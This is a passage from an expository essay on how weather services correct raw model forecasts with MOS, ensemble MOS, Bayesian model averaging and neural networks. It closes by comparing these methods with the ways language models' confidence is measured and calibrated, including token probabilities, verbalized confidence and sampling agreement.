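where Y is the predicted weather, the Xs are the predictors and the a's are fitted coefficients. Least squares picks the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors over the archive. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, gives the solution in matrix form. Let H be a table with one row for each past case and one column for each predictor, plus a column of ones for a₀, and let y be the list of observed outcomes. Then the coefficients are

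a = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

The last step is to test the equation on independent data, because it fits the cases used to derive it better than new ones. Glahn (2022), in *50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory*, cites an example from 1958, before MOS. Two government researchers sorted days at Albany, New York, into three classes by conditions in the upper air. The frequency of rain or snow ranged from 6% in one class to 71% in another in the data they worked from, but from 14% to 63% in new data. A forecaster who had issued probabilities of 6% and 71% for the new data would have been overconfident at both ends.

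The MOS developers tested their equations on a later season. Kalnay recommends holding back a tenth of the cases, fitting the equation to the rest, and repeating this with a different tenth each time.

### Perfect prog

William Klein, who directed the laboratory where Glahn worked, favoured a rival to MOS called perfect prog (short for "perfect prognosis"). Its equations relate observed surface weather to upper-air conditions observed at about the same time. Forecasters put model forecasts into the equations only in daily use, and then treat those forecasts as if they were perfect.

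This had practical advantages. Observations went back much further than any archive of model output, so Klein could fit temperature equations to 18 years of them. The same equations served every forecast range and needed no refitting when the model changed, whereas MOS works only while the model stays much the same. In March 1970 the Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) began feeding the equations output from a better model. The equations' temperature forecasts became about as accurate as those made by forecasters at the National Meteorological Center, and replaced the forecasters' chart within weeks.

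However, perfect-prog equations contain no information about the model's errors. Klein had run into this problem in 1948, when forecast maps were still drawn by hand. His equations put five-day rainfall in the right class about two-thirds of the time when applied to observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time when applied to forecast maps.

In a probability forecast, ignoring the model's errors produces overconfidence. Suppose that rain falls on 80% of days when the air over a station is humid and on 10% of other days. A perfect-prog equation learns these figures from observations, so it gives an 80% chance of rain whenever the model forecasts humid air. But suppose that when the model forecasts humid air for tomorrow, the air turns out humid only 70% of the time. If the chance of rain depends only on the actual humidity, rain follows such a forecast on

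0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%

of occasions. If the model is right only half the time at three days' range, the figure falls to 45%. Regression on archived one-day forecasts would find the 59%, and regression on archived three-day forecasts would find the 45%. Perfect prog would say 80% in both cases.

Kalnay describes the same effect for quantities such as temperature. At very long range, a model's forecast has no relation to what happens. A MOS equation then predicts the long-run average, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the weather, σ². The raw forecast still varies as much as the weather does, but independently of it, so its mean squared error is the sum of the two variances, 2σ², plus the square of any constant bias.

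MOS can also correct errors in timing. If a model tends to bring rain in too late, the humidity it forecasts for a later hour may be the best predictor of rain at an earlier one. The developers therefore gave the selection program forecasts for several hours. The University of Utah course notes *Meteorology 5540* list systematic timing errors among the things perfect prog does not account for.

Glahn judged that perfect prog worked reasonably well for temperature, partly because forecasters and users liked to see some variation in forecasts for later days. It worked badly for probabilities, which have to be reliable. The Weather Service tested a perfect-prog system for rain but never put it into use, and in August 1973 MOS took over the temperature forecasts as well. A correction for a language model based only on how hard people find each question would have the same weakness as perfect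 prog, because it would include no information about that model's own errors.

### From zeros and ones to a chance of rain

Regression can produce probabilities as well as temperatures. Among past cases with the same predictor values, the average outcome is the single prediction with the smallest squared error. If the archive records rain as 1 and no rain as 0, that average is the share of cases with rain, so an equation fitted to these values estimates the probability of rain. Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues note in *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework* that such a fit also minimises the Brier score.

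Here is an invented example. A station has an archive of 400 forecasts, 100 at each of four levels of forecast humidity.

| Forecast humidity | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 of 100 | 2% | −2.2% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 20 of 100 | 20% | 32.6% | 20.7% |
| 70% | 80 of 100 | 80% | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| 90% | 98 of 100 | 98% | 102.2% | 98.2% |

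With H for the forecast humidity in per cent, the least-squares line is

P = 0.5 + 0.0174 × (H − 60)

A straight line gives a chance of rain below zero at the dry end and above 100% at the humid end, because it keeps rising at the same rate. It also fits poorly in the middle, where the observed frequency rises fastest.

The Weather Service cut off impossible values at 0 and 1. Its early rain equations also used only yes-or-no predictors, such as whether the forecast humidity exceeded a certain level. In the example, three such predictors could mark whether humidity is at least 50%, at least 70% and at least 90%. Least squares would start from 2% and add 18 percentage points for the first yes, 60 for the second and 18 for the third, which reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Impossible values can still appear when an equation adds up several kinds of evidence. If rain in the previous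 12 hours added another 5 points, a very humid day after a wet night would get a 103% chance of rain.

Logistic regression removes the fault by fitting an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bH)))

The exponential is always positive, so P always lies between 0 and 1. The curve is a straight line for the log-odds, since ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + bH. No simple formula gives a and b. A computer searches for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which are also the values that minimise log loss. For the example the result is

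P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.134 × (H − 60)))

and the Brier score on the 400 cases drops from 0.099 for the straight line to 0.090.

The Weather Service introduced logistic regression in November 1972 to forecast the chance that any precipitation that fell would be frozen. In later tests it was more accurate than linear regression. But the logistic program could not select predictors, so developers could use linear regression to suggest them. Linear regression with forward selection remains the standard method for MOS, and NOAA mentions logistic regression and neural networks as possible alternatives.

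### One equation for many stations

The first archives covered only a few months, too little to fit a separate equation for each station. The first MOS product, a forecast of surface wind for 105 stations in the eastern United States, began in June 1968 with equations fitted to pooled data from all the stations. The first rain equations pooled data from 80 stations. Each station still got its own probability of rain, because the model forecast different conditions there. But a pooled equation gives the same chance of rain wherever the model's forecast is the same, and the actual chance probably differs between a mountain slope and the valley behind it.

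By 1970 the wind archive was large enough to fit a separate equation for each station. The developers considered about 200 cases per station enough. A yes-or-no event such as rain needs more cases, because if it rains on one day in five, only 40 of 200 cases include rain, while every case in a wind archive includes a measured speed. The developers also pooled stations to predict very low cloud, which matters to pilots but is rare.

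For the nationwide rain forecasts, the developers compromised by using one equation for each region. They grouped stations by how often rain had followed when the model forecast high humidity. The regions became smaller as the archive grew. The equation for frozen precipitation combined local and pooled information differently. The developers first found the model temperature at which rain and snow were equally likely at each station, along with similar thresholds for related variables. They then used the differences between the forecast values and these local thresholds to fit one equation for all stations.

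Splitting the data by season involves the same trade-off. The developers fitted separate equations for April to September and October to March, which let the relationships differ between summer and winter but left fewer cases for fitting each equation. Forecasts of maximum temperature were still too warm or too cold in particular months. Adding the sine and cosine of the day of the year as predictors removed most of this bias. By 1975 the developers had enough data to fit temperature equations for three-month seasons, and the forecasts improved again. Correcting a language model's confidence involves a similar choice between one correction for all subjects and separate corrections that are each fitted to fewer graded answers.

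### MOS against forecasters and raw output

In a year of tests that began in July 1968, MOS rain probabilities were more reliable and had better Brier scores than those issued by local forecasters at 11 Weather Bureau sites. The Bureau started sending MOS rain probabilities for the eastern United States to its offices in February 1969.

Forecasts for the contiguous United States followed on 1 January 1972, covering four 12-hour periods up to 60 hours ahead. They replaced a chart that forecasters at the National Meteorological Center had drawn by judgement. In a year-long comparison, MOS had more skill than those forecasters, with skill measured against the usual frequency of rain for each station and month. MOS was about as good as the local forecasters except in the first period, when they did better. A likely reason is that they could see observations made after the model run, which the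 equations did not use. The people who built MOS made most of these comparisons, but the results were good enough for the national centre to give up its own chart.

Kalnay compares MOS with raw model output for temperature forecasts 24 hours ahead at eight American stations in July and August 1997. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.36 °C for the raw forecast and 2.29 °C for MOS, which used more than ten predictors and several years of data. A regression using only the model's temperature forecast had an error of 2.67 °C. This understates the error to expect on new forecasts, because the regression was tested on the same two months used to fit it, but it suggests that a very simple correction can remove much of the error.

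Forecasters had MOS as a first guess and still improved on it somewhat, according to Kalnay's comparison of maximum temperature forecasts from 1970 to the end of the 1990s. By the end of that period, their two-day forecasts were as good as their one-day forecasts had been in the 1970s. Kalnay attributes most of the long-term improvement to better models and better estimates of the starting conditions.

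MOS forecast strong winds too rarely because least-squares predictions stay closer to the average than the weather does. In 1975 the developers began to "inflate" the wind forecasts, raising those above the average and lowering those below it. The forecasts then included more strong winds, with little change in the overall error. Inflating a well-calibrated rain probability in the same way would make it overconfident.

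### How reliable the rain probabilities became

The Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, several years before MOS covered the country. Forecasters set these probabilities themselves, later with guidance from MOS. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a 1984 review by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, calls the field unique because researchers had evaluated very large sets of its probability forecasts in detail. Glahn and colleagues report good reliability for the MOS probabilities.

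Least squares accounts for part of this. In the archive used for fitting, the errors sum to zero over all cases, and over the cases where any given yes-or-no predictor is "yes". If one predictor is "forecast humidity of at least 70%", the average probability on those days exactly equals the share of those days when it rained. This is guaranteed only for groups that have a predictor in the equation, and not for new cases. NOAA therefore warns that MOS does not correct errors tied to a particular weather pattern and cannot account for unusual climatic conditions.

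## Correcting the spread of ensemble forecasts

A MOS equation turns one model run into one temperature. The equation's past errors give a margin of uncertainty, but that margin is the same every day, even though some days are harder to forecast than others. Weather services run ensembles partly to identify the harder days. If the runs end close together, the forecast should be more reliable than if they scatter. The average of the runs is also usually more accurate than most of the individual runs. ECMWF and its American counterpart have run ensembles operationally since 1992.

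The spread of the runs carries some information about the forecast error. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues studied two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The spread was too small, but the variance of the runs was correlated with the squared error of their average. The correlation was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

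### Runs that agree too much

Meteorologists check the spread with a rank histogram. For each past forecast, they sort the runs from lowest to highest and note where the observation falls, from below the lowest run, through each gap between runs, to above the highest. The histogram counts how often each position occurs. If the runs and the observation come from the same distribution, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat.

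The Pacific Northwest forecasts came from a University of Washington ensemble of five runs, so the observation could fall in any of six positions relative to them. Four of the six lie inside the range of the runs, so that range should have contained the observation 66.7% of the time. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) report in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* that it did so only 29% of the time for temperature and 54% for pressure. The observation fell too often in the two outermost positions, which gives the histogram a U shape. Meteorologists call such an ensemble underdispersive. An ensemble that spreads too widely produces a hump in the middle, and a constant bias produces a slope.

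*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) describes how a U-shaped histogram can also come from a bias that depends on the weather. Suppose the runs have the right spread but are three degrees too warm on cloudy nights and three degrees too cold on clear ones. The observation then falls below most runs on cloudy nights and above most runs on clear ones, so the histogram has a U shape although the spread needs no widening. Even a flat histogram can come from an unreliable ensemble, for example one that spreads too little in winter and too much in summer.

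Raftery and colleagues explain why an ensemble can have an informative spread and still be underdispersive. Most ensembles capture only some sources of forecast error, and those only partly. The spread rises and falls with the uncertainty the ensemble includes, but it always omits the rest. Repeated answers from one language model may agree too much for a similar reason, since they all come from the same model.

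### Ensemble MOS

In 2005 Gneiting and colleagues proposed ensemble model output statistics, or ensemble MOS, which extends MOS to the spread. The forecast is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

temperature ~ N(a + b·m, c + d·S²)

Here m is the average of the runs and S² is their variance. The coefficients a and b correct the average, as in ordinary MOS. The coefficient c is the uncertainty present every day, and d sets how much to add when the runs disagree. Neither c nor d may be negative.

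This form suits ensembles such as ECMWF's, whose runs differ only by random disturbances. The five Washington runs took their starting conditions from different sources, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each run its own coefficient in place of the single b. Using only the average of the five runs made the scores up to 7% worse.

To find the coefficients, a computer searches for the values that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral in the CRPS has an exact solution:

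CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

where y is the observed temperature, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Minimising log loss is the older alternative. Its penalty grows with the square of z, whereas the CRPS grows only in proportion to z, so a few very poor forecasts can push a log-loss fit towards distributions that are too wide. In the temperature test, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% after a log-loss fit and 68.6% after a CRPS fit.

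In an invented example, the fit gives a = −0.2, b = 0.9, c = 2 and d = 1.6, and a fruit grower wants to know the chance of frost on two nights. The five runs average 3 °C for both nights.

| | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (°C) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 |
| Variance of the runs | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Corrected mean | 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Corrected variance | 2 + 1.6 × 2.5 = 6 | 2 + 1.6 × 0.625 = 3 |
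| Corrected standard deviation | 2.45 °C | 1.73 °C |
| Chance of frost, raw | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of frost, corrected | 15% | 7% |

No run goes below freezing on either night, so the raw chance of frost is zero on both. After correction, both nights have a real chance of frost, about twice as high on the night when the runs differ more.

Widening the distribution worsens the score for some outcomes. If the first night's temperature turns out to be 3 °C, the corrected forecast has a CRPS of 0.61 degrees, worse than the raw runs' 0.40. If it turns out to be 0 °C, the corrected forecast does better, with 1.51 against 2.20. The fit balances such cases over the whole archive.

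If d comes out near zero, the spread of the runs did not help predict the size of the error in the data used for the fit. Every forecast then gets nearly the same variance, c, however much the runs disagree, so the method amounts to an ordinary regression on the average of the runs with a fixed margin. In the example, d = 0 and c = 4.5 would give a 12% chance of frost on both nights.

A correction for an underdispersive ensemble can still narrow the range on a day when the runs scatter widely. In a pressure forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia in May 2000, the runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The corrected interval with the same nominal coverage ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9, and the observed pressure fell inside it. The fitted d, the weight on the ensemble variance, was 0.00, and the correlation between variance and squared error was only 0.11 over the 40 days of data used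 for the fit. The correction narrowed the range in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

The spread may be useful even when d is near zero. Three of the five Washington runs were nearly identical. When Gneiting and colleagues used a version of the method that drops redundant runs and recalculates the variance, d for pressure was mostly above zero.

For temperature, ensemble MOS lowered the CRPS by 22%, from 2.07 to 1.61 degrees. The share of observations inside the 66.7% interval rose from 28.7% to 68.6%, and the interval's average width about doubled, from 2.6 to 5.4 degrees. Correcting only the bias of each run lowered the CRPS to 1.89 but put only 31.1% of observations inside the interval, so most of the improvement required correcting the spread too. For pressure, the CRPS fell by 14%. The test covered only 39 days in one region, but other ensembles gave similar results. When ECMWF tried several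 methods on its own forecasts for individual stations, ensemble MOS did best for every variable.

### Bayesian model averaging

A single bell curve has one peak, which is awkward when the runs fall into two groups. Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues introduced to weather forecasting, puts a bell curve around each run and adds the curves together:

p(y) = Σ w_k · N(a_k + b_k·f_k, σ²)

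Here f_k is the forecast of run k, and a_k and b_k correct its bias. The weight w_k is the estimated probability that run k is the best of the ensemble, and the weights add up to 1. To estimate the weights and σ, a computer repeatedly calculates the probability that each run was the best one in each past case, then updates its estimates from those probabilities. Finally, it adjusts σ to minimise the CRPS.

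The variance of the combined forecast is the variance between the corrected runs plus σ², which measures the uncertainty that remains even if one knows which run is best. The raw ensemble is underdispersed because it contains only the variance between runs.

Raftery and colleagues show the method at work on a temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000.

| Run | Forecast | After bias correction | Weight |
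|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 11.4 °C | 12.1 °C | 0.38 |
| ETA | 17.5 °C | 18.1 °C | 0.27 |
| NGM | 18.6 °C | 19.3 °C | 0.03 |
| GEM | 16.9 °C | 17.7 °C | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS | 10.8 °C | 12.4 °C | 0.08 |

The combined curve had one peak near 12 °C and another near 18 °C. Its mean was about 15 °C, which no run had forecast. The observed temperature was 19.5 °C, above all five runs but inside the corrected 90% interval.

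The NGM run came closest, yet it had almost no weight. It had been the third most accurate of the five over the preceding weeks, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the ETA run, so it added little once that run was included. The weights measure average usefulness over the training period and cannot identify the best run on a given day.

On the Washington temperature forecasts, Bayesian model averaging was about as good as ensemble MOS. Its CRPS was 1.62, and its 66.7% intervals contained 66.9% of the observations. The typical error of the combined curve's mean was 8% smaller than that of the plain average of the runs.

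### Forecasts without a bell curve

Temperature errors roughly follow a normal distribution, but wind speed cannot be negative and rainfall is often exactly zero. Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, describe the usual alternatives to the normal distribution. For wind, statisticians cut off a normal distribution at zero or use a log-normal one, whose longer upper tail suits strong winds better. For rain, they fit a distribution that extends below zero and treat the probability below zero as the chance of a dry day.

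Quantile regression doesn't require choosing a shape for the forecast distribution. It predicts chosen percentiles of a weather variable, such as temperature, directly, using a separate equation for each. Statisticians fit the equation for the 90th percentile by minimizing a penalty of 0.9 for each degree the observation is above the prediction and 0.1 for each degree it is below. The expected penalty is lowest when 90% of observations fall below the prediction. Because the equations are separate, the predicted 80th percentile can end up above the 90th, so statisticians add constraints or sort the results.

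A quantile regression forest estimates the percentiles with decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the past cases, for instance by forecast temperature and then by humidity, until each group contains similar cases. The same splits place a new forecast in one group, and the temperatures observed in that group form its predicted distribution. The forest averages these distributions over many trees. It cannot predict temperatures outside the range in its archive, which is a handicap when the archive is short.

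Analog methods search the archive for the past forecasts most like today's and use the weather that followed them. Vannitsem and colleagues note that a longer archive contains closer matches but takes more computing to search. If the method takes the weather over a whole region from each matching day, it also keeps the relationships between neighbouring places realistic.

Most other methods correct each place separately and lose that relation. A flood forecaster needs to know whether heavy rain will fall on several valleys at once, which separate probabilities for each valley don't show. One method, ensemble copula coupling, restores the relation by drawing one value per run from each corrected distribution and assigning the values to the runs in their original rank order. The run that was wettest at a station before the correction is still the wettest there afterwards.

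### Neural networks

Ensemble MOS usually uses only the forecasts of the variable it corrects. A weather model also forecasts cloud, humidity, wind and sunshine, all of which may affect the error in its temperature forecast. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) trained a neural network to use these other forecasts.

The network takes about 40 inputs: the average and spread of the ensemble for each of 18 weather variables, plus the location and altitude of the station and the altitude of the model's grid point. One layer of intermediate nodes combines them, and the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Training adjusts the connections to minimise the CRPS, which ensemble MOS also minimises. A single network serves all stations, but it learns two numbers for each station that describe local peculiarities.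 Rasp and Lerch trained ten such networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs.

One study compared correction methods on two-day ECMWF temperature forecasts for about 500 German stations in 2016. Each method was trained on data from either 2015 alone or 2007 to 2015.

| Method | CRPS, one year of data | CRPS, nine years of data | Gain over raw, nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
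| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 | |
| Ensemble MOS, same coefficients everywhere | 1.01 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Ensemble MOS, fitted to each station | 0.90 | 0.90 | 22% |
| The same, with extra predictors | 0.85 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.78 | 33% |

With nine years of data, the neural network had the best score at 73.5% of stations, but ensemble MOS with extra predictors came close, so most of the gain does not depend on the network. Methods fitted to each station often did better at coastal and offshore stations. The forest improved most with the longer archive, while simple ensemble MOS hardly changed.

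The network made little use of the spread of the temperature runs. That spread had a correlation of only 0.15 with the forecast error and was about half the typical error. The corrected spread was 95% of the error. Besides the temperature forecast, the most important inputs were the altitudes of the station and grid point, and quantities related to sunshine. Similarly, *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) reports that gust forecasts improved when the network received the averages of the weather variables but not their spreads.

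*Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) still uses Rasp and Lerch's design as a benchmark. The German weather service has also tested neural networks for gust warnings.

Correcting an underdispersive ensemble usually widens its prediction intervals, which makes them less useful for planning. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) trained networks on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) plus a penalty for wide intervals. For temperature at 122 European stations, the intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower, with minimal loss of coverage and no worse CRPS. The penalised score is not proper, because a forecaster can expect a better score by giving a narrower forecast than they believe, so Baran and Mihalina needed to judge the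 result by the ordinary CRPS on new data. They suggest that the penalty works by steering training towards a more accurate mean.

### AI weather models

ECMWF now runs two ensembles side by side, one that solves the equations of physics and one, operational since July 2025, that learned to forecast from past weather data. The second produces a forecast about ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts up to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations around the world, before and after post-processing, using 50 runs from each.

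Before correction, the physics model was better at every range, and the AI model's CRPS was about 4% worse. Both models had strongly U-shaped rank histograms and scored worse than a climatology made of the station's last 50 observations.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles with ensemble MOS and, separately, with quantile regression. All the corrected forecasts beat climatology up to day 11. With ensemble MOS, the physics model kept a significant lead only for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, the AI model was at times slightly ahead, but not significantly. Most of the difference between the raw forecasts was therefore systematic error that could be removed using a track record. This means a ranking of raw models can be a poor guide to which will be better after correction.

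Ensemble MOS had a better CRPS in the first few days, while quantile regression gave flatter histograms at every lead time. Neither method completely removed the underdispersion.

The comparison covers one variable, and the test forecasts span only 79 days in autumn 2025. The AI model's coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, may partly explain why its raw forecasts did worse at individual stations. An ECMWF comparison from an earlier period, using other stations, found the raw AI wind forecasts better in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, so the exact differences may already be out of date.

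### Where extra skill comes from

Vannitsem and colleagues note that no statistical correction can add information absent from its inputs, and Rasp and Lerch's experiments illustrate this limit. When Rasp and Lerch gave a network only the average and spread of the temperature forecasts, it scored 1.01, about the same as ensemble MOS with the same inputs. Adding a layer that could learn nonlinear relationships did not help. The network did better than ensemble MOS only when it also received other weather variables and information about each station.

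Extra predictors can also raise resolution, because they let a correction separate cases that have the same raw probability. The rule that recalibration cannot raise resolution applies to correction maps whose only input is the raw probability, which must treat all such cases alike.

Suppose an ensemble gives a 30% chance of frost on 200 nights, and frost occurs on 60 of them. These forecasts are already calibrated, so a recalibration that uses only the forecast probability would leave them at 30%. But the model also forecast clear skies on 100 of those nights, 50 of which had frost, and cloud on the other 100, 10 of which had frost. A correction that also uses the cloud forecast can give 50% on the clear nights and 10% on the cloudy ones. The forecasts remain calibrated, and the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17 entirely because resolution improves.

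The model's output contained information about cloud that the frost probability did not fully use. Other useful information comes from outside the model, such as the true altitude of a station well above its grid point. Neither source helps if a small error in the starting conditions sends every run of a storm forecast along the wrong track and nothing in the output distinguishes that day from others. The correction can then only give the usual range of error for storm forecasts.

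## The confidence signals a language model supplies

A weather model outputs many quantities that a correction can use, but a language model outputs text, so a confidence figure has to come from that text or from the calculation behind it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 ways of getting one. Eleven need only the model's text, and 16 need figures from inside the model. Four signals cover the main approaches.

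| Signal | How to get it | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read off the probability of each piece of text in the answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask for a percentage | A few words of output | Text only |
| Second pass | Show the model its answer and read the probability of "True" | One short request | Token probabilities |
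| Agreement | Ask many times and count answers with the same meaning | Typically 5 to 50 full answers | Text only |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, so if the model gives "B" a probability of 80%, its raw confidence in B is 80%.

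Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks with length. Three tokens at 90% each give 73%, and ten give 35%. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, which is 90% in both cases. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is right, because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Neither formula is always better. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), averaging gave a DeepSeek model the better Brier score on science questions (0.427 against 0.582), but multiplying without averaging was better for Microsoft's Phi-2 (0.228 against 0.269).

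Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons at length before answering, because the final token may only repeat a conclusion the model has already written. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a case in which a higher answer probability from the same model predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off and a wrong one with reasoning switched on. Outside users often cannot see these probabilities. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rate their own confidence because most closed models, such as GPT-5, do not reveal token probabilities.

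### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model states in its text when asked. It works with any model. ConfidenceBench asks for it together with the answer, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) asks for it in a separate request that includes the model's full answer. The model produces the number the same way it produces any other text, so the number may partly reflect how the request is worded.

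The right confidence figure also depends on whether the model is asked for it before or after attempting the problem. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Its estimate should be 60% before every attempt, but afterwards it should ideally be high for the six right answers and low for the four wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are two different probabilities and trains a model to state both. A correction map fitted to one would not suit the other. The estimates in the mathematics experiment described earlier were made before the attempt, and the high ones were often based on a plausible first step that never became a proof.

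### A second pass

In a second pass, the model is given the question and its own proposed answer and is prompted to classify the answer as true or false. The confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that this worked reasonably well, although models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Also showing the model many of its other attempts at the question improved the results considerably.

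In the science test above, the second pass beat the averaged token probability for both models. Phi-2's Brier score improved from 0.269 to about 0.21, and the DeepSeek model's from 0.427 to about 0.36. But the DeepSeek model still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The last signal comes from asking the model the same question several times. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the answers can differ. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) collects five answers and puts two in the same group if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. The confidence in an answer is its group's share of the five answers.

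Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, so the confidence in Canberra is 70%. Semantic entropy summarises the disagreement in one number, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers with each meaning. Here it is 0.80, and it would be zero if all ten answers agreed. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but ten answers take ten times as much compute as one. Five answers can only give confidences in steps of 20 percentage points.

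This closely resembles a weather ensemble. The share of answers corresponds to the share of runs, and randomly choosing tokens varies the answers as altering the starting data varies the runs. In both cases, the sample is small and its members can agree too much.

Sampling a language model repeatedly differs from running a weather ensemble in what varies. A weather service alters the starting data because it does not know the exact state of the atmosphere, so the spread of forecasts reflects that uncertainty. Repeated sampling varies only the choice of tokens, while what the model learned in training stays the same. If it learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten answers will be Sydney and the confidence will be 100%. Weather runs also share their model's faults, but faults such as too much afternoon rain recur in recognisable conditions, so a track record can reveal them.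 An error about one capital gives little clue to which other facts the model has wrong. A correction map can lower the 100% to the share of unanimous answers that are right, but it cannot identify the wrong ones.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and finds that they are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. According to Althoubi's summary of that work, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. On questions that exploit common human misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* measured an AUROC of 0.58.

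*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of a leading model's answers to a hard science question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi cautions against reading that figure too precisely, because students ran the tests separately without recording exact model versions. The same confident errors often reappeared with different prompts and, in an exploratory check, in other companies' models. Pooling several companies' models, as some weather ensembles pool sources, may therefore help less than hoped.

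Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six of eight attempts are wrong, with four answers of 12 and two of 15, that chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 47%. On competition mathematics, reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51% in the smaller model, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The models made far fewer errors with reasoning on, but disagreement among their answers was a weaker sign of the remaining errors.

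### Why pretrained models can be calibrated

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They score it by log loss on tokens, which does not take into account the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why agreement in meaning among a model's answers can still be calibrated.

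When 70% of a model's answers to a question share one meaning, that meaning might be right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. This would turn 70% into 60% and lower the average log loss on those questions by about 0.02. Training that minimises log loss should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement remains, but they have only partial proofs that ordinary training makes the easy ones.

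To make the adjustment, the model has to start changing probabilities at the first token, so it must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a mathematics problem that takes many steps. The theory therefore predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration when they write out their reasoning first.

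Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The same models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems, since their most common answer was almost always right even though many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. In another test, models that could more easily learn to predict the spread of their own answers were also better calibrated.

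The theory covers questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on collections of common misconceptions. A well-calibrated model can also repeat the same wrong answer consistently. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time it is asked each of 100 questions, and 97 of those answers are right, it is well calibrated, but asking again will not reveal which three are wrong.

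### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a checker accepts. This post-training often uses rewards in place of log loss, and a reward for right answers does not favour honest probabilities. Suppose answer A is right with probability 60% and answer B with 40%. A model that gives A a share s of the time earns an average reward of

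0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

which is highest at s = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, so agreement rises to 100% while accuracy is 60%. Scoring a forecaster by plain distance has the same effect.

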